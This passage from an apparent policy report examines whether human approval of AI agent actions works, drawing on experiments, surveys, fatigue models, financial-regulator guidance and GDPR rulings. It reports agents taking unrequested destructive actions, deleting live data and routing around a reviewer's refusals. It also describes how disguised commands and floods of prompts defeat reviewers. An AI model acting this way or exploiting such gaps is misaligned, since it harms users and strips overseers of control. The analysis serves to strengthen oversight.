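| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a law had required both the human and software checks, and either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is six more than the software would have stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the software missed. Commands that got past the software also tended to get past the testers, so the human check added less than even its low catch rate would suggest.

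The testers also got worse over the course of a session. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. The two groups are different, but the small gap between 5 and 3 percent suggests that whether a command was dangerous had little effect on the testers' answers late in a session.

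### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published the experiment to explain why that product was becoming the default. It did not list the commands or say how many different ones the researchers used. If a few commands recurred across hundreds of sessions, the automated reviewer's 89 percent is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgments. Without the list, outsiders also can't check whether a competent developer would have recognised the danger.

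The testers were paid to take part and had no stake in the code. A developer who could lose a week's work would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

Differences between fast and slow clickers, as well as fatigue, could explain the decline over a session. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been careless from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would have helped to rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether its position was random.

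Coding prompts also differ from other approvals that a law might require because they arrive constantly, in technical language, while the developer is trying to do something else. An accounts clerk who approves six payments a day sees an amount and a payee, and a manager who approves a rejection letter can open the applicant's file. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore poor evidence of how well the clerk or the manager would catch a dangerous action.

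Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment. A day after it was published, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks through hidden instructions.

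Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Some of those actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so some people do review carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

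### A test with everyday tasks

The closest independent experiment produced a catch rate more than four times as high. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

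One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6 percent of the unwanted actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each action.

Approval varied with the request. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but which seems mostly harmless. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked about two thirds of the unwanted actions, but 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

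Participants in the experiment had an easier task than someone approving a coding agent's commands. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and participants could compare it with a short list of errands. They had also just answered questions about when an assistant should ask permission. Most importantly, more than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so participants saw an unwanted action every few minutes and had a reason to keep checking. An office worker may go weeks without seeing one. The 59.6 percent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for most workplaces, and 13.6 percent may be too pessimistic.

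### Approval in everyday use

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

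The approval rates also leave out actions users never see. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have run the agent in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Another comparison comes from real work, where users did have something to lose. Anthropic analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

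This makes it harder to dismiss the experiment's results as the product of bored testers. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review changes to live systems by hand, so manual sessions may include more work that could cause serious damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. The comparison shows that serious harm gets past manual approval in practice, but it doesn't show that manual approval caused the difference.

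Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these figures imply. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Some chose more than one answer. Many look only at part of a request, such as the file name.

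Three quarters of the volunteers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine. A clearly dangerous command ought to trigger these sensible rules, but the volunteers were describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overrate their diligence.

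A larger survey found less careful habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review, and 64 percent said they often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for access to the internet and outside services (36 percent) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21 percent). Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A company's thorough code reviews therefore don't show that its staff examine an agent's actions, which may leave no trace in the code.

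### Prompts that hide the effect

Some reviewers fail because the screen does not show them what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent caused actual harm, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses. Among the reports that showed whether people could recover from the damage, 40 percent involved a permanent loss.

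Zhong and colleagues counted failures of user review as one of the causes in 105 reports, or 36 percent. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, and six reports had both problems. A report could have several causes, and failures of the model and of the software around it were more common than failures of user review.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for both words afterwards. A reader needs some skill to see that this script is harmless. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the setup file contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

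Willison describes an attack that exploits this gap. An agent follows a software package's instructions to download some model files with a helper program, which secretly steals data. A reviewer could study the command for an hour and find nothing wrong. A screen that showed which files a program was about to read or send might help, but training and rest would not.

The 80 cases of automatic approval differ because nobody reviewed the actions. According to Zhong and colleagues, users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A legally required approval step that users could not switch off would have shown those actions to a person, but someone who wanted to switch it off might well have approved them without checking.

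Public reports can't show how often review fails, because people write about a wiped drive but seldom about a dangerous command they refused. The study still helps identify what goes wrong, and it gives good evidence that unclear prompts are a separate problem from inattention.

### Fatigue and habit

The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue, although the doubt about fast clickers still applies. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

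Records of code review show that approval rates can rise over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, in 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent, and the reviewers who became more approving were generally those who commented less.

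Yu and colleagues checked some innocent explanations for the rise in approvals. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. But the researchers did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and had less to comment on. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the command was dangerous whenever it appeared.

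In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that 112 primary care clinicians became less likely to accept medical alerts as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones. The researchers found no effect of workload by itself. If the same holds for people reviewing agent actions, giving them fewer cases would help less than removing requests that contain no new information.

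But fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participants. These participants approved 46 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who faces hundreds. It does show that people approve many unwanted actions even before fatigue sets in.

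### Deference to the agent

Automation bias could explain some of those early mistakes. The best evidence comes from a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. The participants had only four decisions to make during the analysis, each between two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this.

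The experts chose the agent's preferred option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A coin flip had determined the agent's preference, so the experts' own views could not have caused the match. They made so few decisions that fatigue is an unlikely explanation, and a lack of expertise is also unlikely.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts really make the decisions that matter, and on that question the result is worrying. When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. However, both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also argued honestly for its side, and some participants may have been convinced by the argument itself rather than by the fact that it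 came from a machine. An expert who follows an agent's advice when choosing between two sound methods might still refuse to let it delete a database.

None of these studies isolates automation bias in the approval of dangerous actions. To do so, researchers would have to show people the same command twice, once as an agent's proposal and once as a colleague's. The records in Yu and colleagues' study come closest. Reviewers approved agents' code less often than human code in January 2025, but about ten percentage points more often than human code by June. This looks like growing deference, but differences in the code could also explain it.

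### Lack of expertise

Skill helps people catch errors that are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, although participants knew that those checks covered only the basics. Beginners found and fixed 16.7 percent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

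When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of cases. A law requiring reviewers to certify that they were sure would therefore have done little to prevent these misses.

General awareness of danger does not replace skill either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, were also more likely than others to approve most types of action without close review. A compulsory course on the risks of AI might therefore change little.

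How much expertise a reviewer needs depends on the request. Participants in Yan's study had no software background but blocked most of the unwanted actions, because anyone can understand requests like "buy a lounge pass". Requiring qualified reviewers for every approval would waste skilled people's time on such requests, but if the law accepted any human reviewer, a beginner could approve a shell script.

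### Pressure to finish

The evidence that people check less under time pressure is plausible but weak, because almost all of it is self-reported. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another said that, with three hours to finish a job, they would read nothing and just test whether the result worked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews, people likewise said they checked less when short of time.

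In the programming tasks, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This is consistent with haste causing errors, but fixing a defect also takes time. None of these studies tested the effect of haste by giving one group a tight deadline and another a loose one. Even so, an employer can control deadlines more easily than attention. A reviewer who must also finish the agent's task also has more reason to approve its actions than an independent reviewer does.

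### What helps reviewers

Feedback may help people catch more defects. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 27.8 percent of the hidden defects in the first half and 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Practice with the tasks could account for some of the gain.

A visible failure also seemed to make people alert, but only for about one task. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the checks had failed. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 cases, though these numbers are small.

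Developers also seem to review actions more carefully when they have something concrete to inspect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who look at diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and changes to live systems. But careful developers may be more likely to read diffs in the first place, so the survey does not prove that showing diffs to others would make them more careful.

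Even a correct refusal may not prevent the harm. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues of refusing several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. An approval law would have to define what a refusal covers. If it covers only the exact command, an agent refused permission to delete a folder could still delete the files in it one at a time.

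## What happens to approval when agents take thousands of actions?

A company with fifty AI agents, each making 2,000 tool calls a day, has 100,000 calls a day to control. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take a person 833 hours. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, notes in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, so each agent's 2,000 calls may amount to only a few tasks.

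### How much time review takes

Daily review time equals the number of calls per day times the share that need approval times the time spent on each request. The company can change the share by choosing different triggers for approval. The time per request depends on what the reviewer has to check. People in Yan's experiment needed about eight seconds for a plainly worded request, while someone who has to open a contract or trace a script could easily need five minutes.

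| Share of calls that need approval | Requests a day | At 8 seconds each | At 30 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 11 hours | 42 hours | 417 hours |
| 0.2% | 200 | 27 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours |

At 30 seconds each, one employee could handle the 200 requests in 100 minutes, while the 5,000 requests would take about seven people reviewing for six hours a day. A single broad trigger, such as "any message to an outsider", could raise the share of a company's calls that need approval from 0.2 percent to 5 percent. But at 0.2 percent, 99,800 calls a day run without anyone looking at them.

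These totals hold only if requests arrive when someone is free to answer them. Agents also work at night and at weekends, and covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time employees. A company that promised prompt answers around the clock would need that many people even if reviews took only 100 minutes a day.

One of the FSB's case studies involves a similar volume. An insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment, or roughly 190 each working day. AI now drafts each assessment and the underwriting team reviews it. The turnaround used to be one to three days and is now about 45 seconds. If that figure includes the review, the underwriters can't be doing much more than glancing at the draft.

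### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that each request draws on. Turan listed 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge, such as installing a software package or running a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous.

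Software then gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and an AI model scores the rest. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the others go to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold therefore sends the reviewer more requests.

To compare thresholds, Turan assigns a penalty to each mistake: 1 for asking about a safe action, 5 for running an action that needed approval, and 50 for running one that the software should have blocked. With these penalties and a reviewer who never tires, asking about almost everything gives the lowest total penalty, because the scores separate safe actions from dangerous ones poorly. To keep every dangerous action from running automatically, the software had to send nearly every safe action to the reviewer too. A stronger AI model improved the scores only slightly.

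Turan then replaces the tireless reviewer with one whose reliability, r, depends on ℓ, the number of requests handled so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

When the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50 percent at the 50th. It stays at 20 percent from the 65th request onwards.

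A dangerous action can now get through in two ways: the software runs it without asking, or the tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried different thresholds to find the share of requests that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
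|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 does best when sent about 80 of the 125 actions. Sending the other 45 as well lets through about 12 more dangerous actions, even though the reviewer then sees all 125. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by wearing a reviewer down with harmless requests.

Turan modeled the reviewer as a formula and tested no real people. Turan states that the harm from too many requests follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Evidence that fatigue occurs has to come from elsewhere, such as the decline among Anthropic's testers.

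These numbers are unlikely to apply to office work. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation are dangerous, so sending fewer for review means missing many chances to catch a dangerous one. In ordinary work, where danger is rare, a company could probably cut a much larger share of approval requests and miss little, provided its triggers select the right actions for review. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike any real person, and never recovers after a break.

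Turan's labels are also open to dispute. Three AI models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, labelled the same actions with only moderate agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the models did, but a company using Turan's method would still have to decide whose judgment of danger to base its threshold on.

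### When more gates catch fewer dangerous actions

The condition under which extra gates do harm doesn't depend on Turan's formula. Suppose the existing gates send a reviewer d dangerous actions, of which the reviewer catches a share p. New gates add x more dangerous actions, along with many harmless ones, and the longer queue lowers the average catch rate to q. The reviewer used to catch d × p dangerous actions and now catches (d + x) × q. The new gates therefore reduce the number caught if:

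(d + x) × q < d × p, which is the same as q / p < d / (d + x)

New approval gates do harm when they increase the number of dangerous actions a reviewer sees but reduce the share of those actions the reviewer catches by a larger factor.

For example, an agent proposes ten dangerous actions in a day, and the reviewer behaves like Turan's with a capacity of 25:

| | Narrow gates | Wide gates |
|---|---|---|
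| Requests | 25 | 100 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 8 | 10 |
| Average catch rate | 100% | 56% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 8 | 5.6 on average |

The wide gates would have needed an average catch rate of 80 percent just to match the narrow ones.

Real catch rates can fall further than that. If a company's average fell as steeply as the rate among Anthropic's testers, from 17 to 5 percent, its reviewer would have to see 3.4 times as many dangerous actions to catch the same number as before. Adding gates can't achieve this if the existing ones already cover more than about 30 percent of all dangerous actions, because too few remain. In practice the average would fall less, since the reviewer would still catch dangerous actions at the higher rate early in each session.

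Under the formula, extra gates are harmless if the catch rate doesn't fall, and any gate that sends even one more dangerous action to review helps. The catch rate may usually hold steady at low volumes, such as the 18 prompts in Yan's experiment. New gates also don't tire the existing reviewer if somebody else handles their requests.

The order of review also matters. A clerk with a queue of 100 payments can check the riskiest first, so that the extra requests come last and don't distract from the important ones. This requires payments that can wait. When an agent has stopped in the middle of a task and needs an answer now, a reviewer can't rank its request against later ones because nobody yet knows what they will be.

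### How misses accumulate

A catch rate that sounds high for one request gives much less protection over many. If a reviewer independently catches each dangerous request with probability 0.89, the rate Anthropic's automated reviewer achieved, its chance of catching all ten out of ten is 0.89^10, or about 31 percent, so at least one will probably get through.

| Catch rate for each request | Chance of catching all ten | Average number missed |
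|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 89% | 31% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 0.05 |

If the fifty agents together made one dangerous request each working day, a reviewer who catches 89 percent of such requests would have about a 10 percent chance of catching all of them in a month of 20 working days. That risk may be acceptable for refunds but not for permanent deletions.

The same calculation applies when an agent responds to a refusal by proposing nine other ways to get the same result, because the reviewer has to recognise all ten.

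The calculation assumes that each miss is independent. In practice, a reviewer who doesn't understand one disguised command will probably miss the next one like it. In the extreme case, where all ten requests use the same trick, the reviewer has an 89 percent chance of catching them all and an 11 percent chance of missing them all. The average is still 1.1 misses a month, but they come ten at a time, which could be disastrous for the company. A second reviewer with the same training would add little, but one with different knowledge may help a lot.

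### Ways to match requests to reviewers

The company with 5,000 requests a day and one reviewer, who can answer 720 in six hours, has several ways to close the gap. Each puts the cost on different people:

| Response | What happens at the company | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer gates | Requests fall from 5,000 to 200 a day | 4,800 more calls run without review | Anyone those calls harm, including outsiders |
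| More reviewers | Seven people review for six hours a day | Wages and dull work | The company and its staff |
| Limit on the agents' rate of action | The agents make 14,400 calls a day instead of 100,000 | Lost output | The company and customers who wait |
| Batching | The reviewer sees 100 groups of 50 requests | Less attention to each action | Anyone harmed by an action the reviewer overlooks |
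| Stopping when no reviewer is free | The unanswered requests wait | Delay and half-finished tasks | The company and whoever needs the result |

Requiring approval for fewer actions is cheapest for the company, and can be the safest choice if the actions that still need approval include most of the dangerous ones. But the company saves reviewers' wages while others may suffer the harm, so it has a reason to cut too many approvals. It can also reduce requests without giving up protection by removing functions the agents don't need or making their actions reversible.

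A company that hires enough reviewers to cover the hours may still have too few to keep them alert. Seven reviewers would each answer more than 700 requests a day, far beyond the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. At 50 requests each, the company would need 100 reviewers, or two for every agent. That estimate is probably too high, since people recover during breaks, but it suggests that a company can't always solve the problem by hiring. Using an automated reviewer instead raises the separate question of whether software can give the approval the law requires.

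A rate limit slows the agents to the pace of human review. If people can answer 720 requests a day and 5 percent of calls need approval, the agents can make at most 720 / 0.05 = 14,400 calls a day. Each agent would make 288 calls a day instead of 2,000, and the company would lose about 86 percent of the activity it bought the agents for. Its managers would have a strong reason to reconsider the triggers for approval. Limiting only the actions that need approval would do less damage, because the agents could carry on with everything else.

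Batching saves time mostly by reducing the attention each action gets. If the reviewer spends two minutes on a group of 50 requests, the day's work takes 3 hours 20 minutes, but each request gets 2.4 seconds. That may be enough for 50 refunds of similar size if the screen shows the total and highlights the unusual ones, but it isn't enough for 50 different shell commands. Batching also makes the first request in a group wait for the last.

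When no reviewer is free, only stopping guarantees review before every gated action, but stopping can also cause harm. A travel agent's software might cancel a customer's old flight, then lose the seat on the new one while waiting overnight for permission to buy it. The reviewer should approve both steps together before the software takes the first. Some urgent safety measures also need the exception that the model clause allows.

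If a law required approval but didn't say what happens when no reviewer is available, the other responses would be optional. The company could keep one reviewer, let the backlog grow by 4,280 requests a day, and eventually tell that person to clear it on a short deadline. If the law instead kept every unanswered request on hold, having too few reviewers would slow the agents down, and the company would bear most of the consequences of its decision.

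Holding requests isn't enough, because a reviewer under pressure can approve one every two seconds and keep the queue empty. The law would also need to limit how many requests one person may answer in a day. There is too little evidence to set a single limit in a statute, and the right limit for payments surely differs from the one for shell commands. A regulator could instead require each company to set its own limit, justify it with tests on its own reviewers, and hold any requests above it.

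### What financial regulators did in 2026

Finance had a version of this problem before AI agents. Trading programs place orders faster than anyone can read them, so markets rely on kill switches, which shut a program down, and circuit breakers, which pause trading. In 2026, financial regulators gave similar advice on agents, saying that a person should approve some actions in advance and be able to stop the rest.

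The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose roughly 130 members oversee 99 percent of the world's capital markets, published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. It gives supervisors areas to consider, questions to ask firms and indicators to track. The toolkit is non-binding and non-prescriptive and covers every type of AI, including agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

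The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human oversight, according to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a blog post from a company that sells software to such firms:

- Human in control: a person decides everything.
- Human in the loop: the AI acts, but a person approves at each gate.
- Human on the loop: the AI runs the work while a person monitors it and can step in.
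- Human out of the loop: the AI acts without real-time review.

Supervisors are supposed to work out for themselves which level a firm has reached, rather than accept the firm's own description. An approval law would require the second level for high-impact actions. According to ipushpull, the firms it talks to are between the second and third levels, and work done after a trade tends to be at the third because a mistake there puts less money at risk.

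In *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of the IA talks AI podcast for UK investment managers, Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, said that supervisors will always expect at least "a human somewhere in the chain". He said a firm must be able to show human involvement and to shut the AI down if necessary. Nathanail thought that AI might eventually make some decisions without a human involved, but that the industry was not quite ready for that yet.

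"Somewhere in the chain" is a much weaker requirement than approval before each high-impact action. A manager who set an agent's limits in January and could switch it off might count as being in the chain. Nathanail avoided more detail on the grounds that AI changes too fast and precise instructions would soon be out of date. The firm, its board and its senior managers remain responsible whatever the level of oversight, and can't pass that responsibility to a model or its supplier.

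The FSB was more specific about approval in the consultation draft it issued on 10 June. It acknowledged "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions" as firms use more agents. It considered human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gave the approval of a health insurance claim as an example. For agents, it suggested narrower gates:

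- approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent
- approval by one or two people for financial transactions above a certain value
- a person between the agent and the payment system, so that the agent cannot send money directly

For the remaining actions, the draft described people who step in only when necessary, AI that monitors other AI and alerts a person, and kill switches that can stop an agent or gradually return its work to staff. It recommended that firms decide in advance what would trigger a switch from one form of oversight to another. It also recommended rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, which would at least reduce the temptation to rush through the queue.

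The FSB therefore relies mainly on requiring fewer approvals, backed by the power to stop an agent. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the draft's section on human oversight sets no transaction threshold and no maximum number of requests per reviewer. A bank could follow every suggestion and still send one employee 700 requests a day. Firms can choose among the practices, which create no legal obligations.

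The FSB's final guidance, released in October, also contains 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), but each firm chooses its own triggers.

Replies to the consultation disagreed about how much freedom firms should have. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, asked the FSB to keep to principles and not let its examples become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* argued that a menu of practices needs minimum requirements. Under its proposal, good practice elsewhere could not make up for an untested emergency stop, a missing audit trail or an agent's unrestricted access to customers'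 money. It also warned that human review can decay into routine approval well before the volume becomes unmanageable. Certavixx has a commercial interest in stricter assurance, but its objection to a pure menu is sound, because firms will tend to choose the cheapest practices.

In several of the FSB's examples of calling people only when necessary, the trigger comes from the AI itself, such as a low confidence score. This saves a great deal of review time, but Shankar, who replied as an individual, pointed out that an agent that is confidently wrong won't trigger a review. The security agencies advise that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, which would rule out relying on such a trigger alone.

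Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* goes further, describing 2026 as the year regulators conceded that human oversight cannot keep up with agents. Its evidence is mixed. The Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on checking models, but they were preparing to ask for views on how to handle such systems. At the Bank of England's meetings with the industry, the challenge to the idea of a human in the loop came from firms, which would save money if regulators dropped it. The FSB's remark about real-time monitoring is better evidence, but it applies to watching every decision, not to approving a few large ones.

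Banks also have better evidence than most companies for choosing those few. A software company may never learn which approved commands were dangerous, but a bank usually finds out which payments were fraudulent. Turan excludes bank fraud from the capacity argument because a bank can compare its reviewers and its software with what happened and use whichever does better. It could use the same records to see how quickly its reviewers' catch rate falls as their queue grows, and set the transaction value that triggers approval accordingly.

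## How can a court or regulator tell a real approval from a rubber stamp?

If an employee answers 700 approval requests a day, the log looks much the same whether they examined each request or rubber-stamped them all by approving them unread. Data protection law has addressed this distinction the longest. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and follows a similar rule from 1995, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

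A company may make such decisions without involving a human only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person affected explicitly consents. Many companies say a human is involved, so regulators and courts have had to work out when that involvement is real.

### What the GDPR expects of the human

In guidelines adopted in 2018, the European data protection authorities warn companies not to fabricate human involvement. Anyone reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, adds that many supposedly automated decisions involve a human somewhere, but that this person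 has to play an active part.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains how even a diligent reviewer can fail this standard. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer with access to the worker's calendar would find a dentist's appointment, but one who is allowed to see only the software's own data has nothing to add, and the decision may still count as solely automated.

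Reviewers can also have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. In another of the Dutch examples, a firm that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers could still approve any single claim, but they know what their employer wants. An employer could put similar pressure on people who review an AI agent's actions by requiring them to explain refusals but not approvals.

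The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. A Council draft appeared to drop them, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the existing rules stay in force until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

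The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan, even though the bank formally decides afterwards. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It had also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know the method.

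The same gap could arise with agents. A company that sells purchasing agents can say that its customer's employee approves every order, even if the employee doesn't know why the agent chose one supplier over another. The ruling gives courts a reason to look past the formal approval to what determines the result.

The phrase "almost all cases" is a poor test for agents, though, because a careful reviewer of a good agent also approves almost everything.

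### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether human review at Uber was real. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings.

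That process did not convince the court in three of the four cases, although it sounds better than most approval gates because it involved two people, written instructions and a duty to look beyond the software. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling.

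The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interviewer can still have a closed mind, but the meeting gave Uber a chance to learn something from the driver that its software did not have.

A ruling on the same day concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, its drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", among other things. The court treated several of the two companies' automated processes, including fraud scores and the allocation of rides, as decisions under Article 22.

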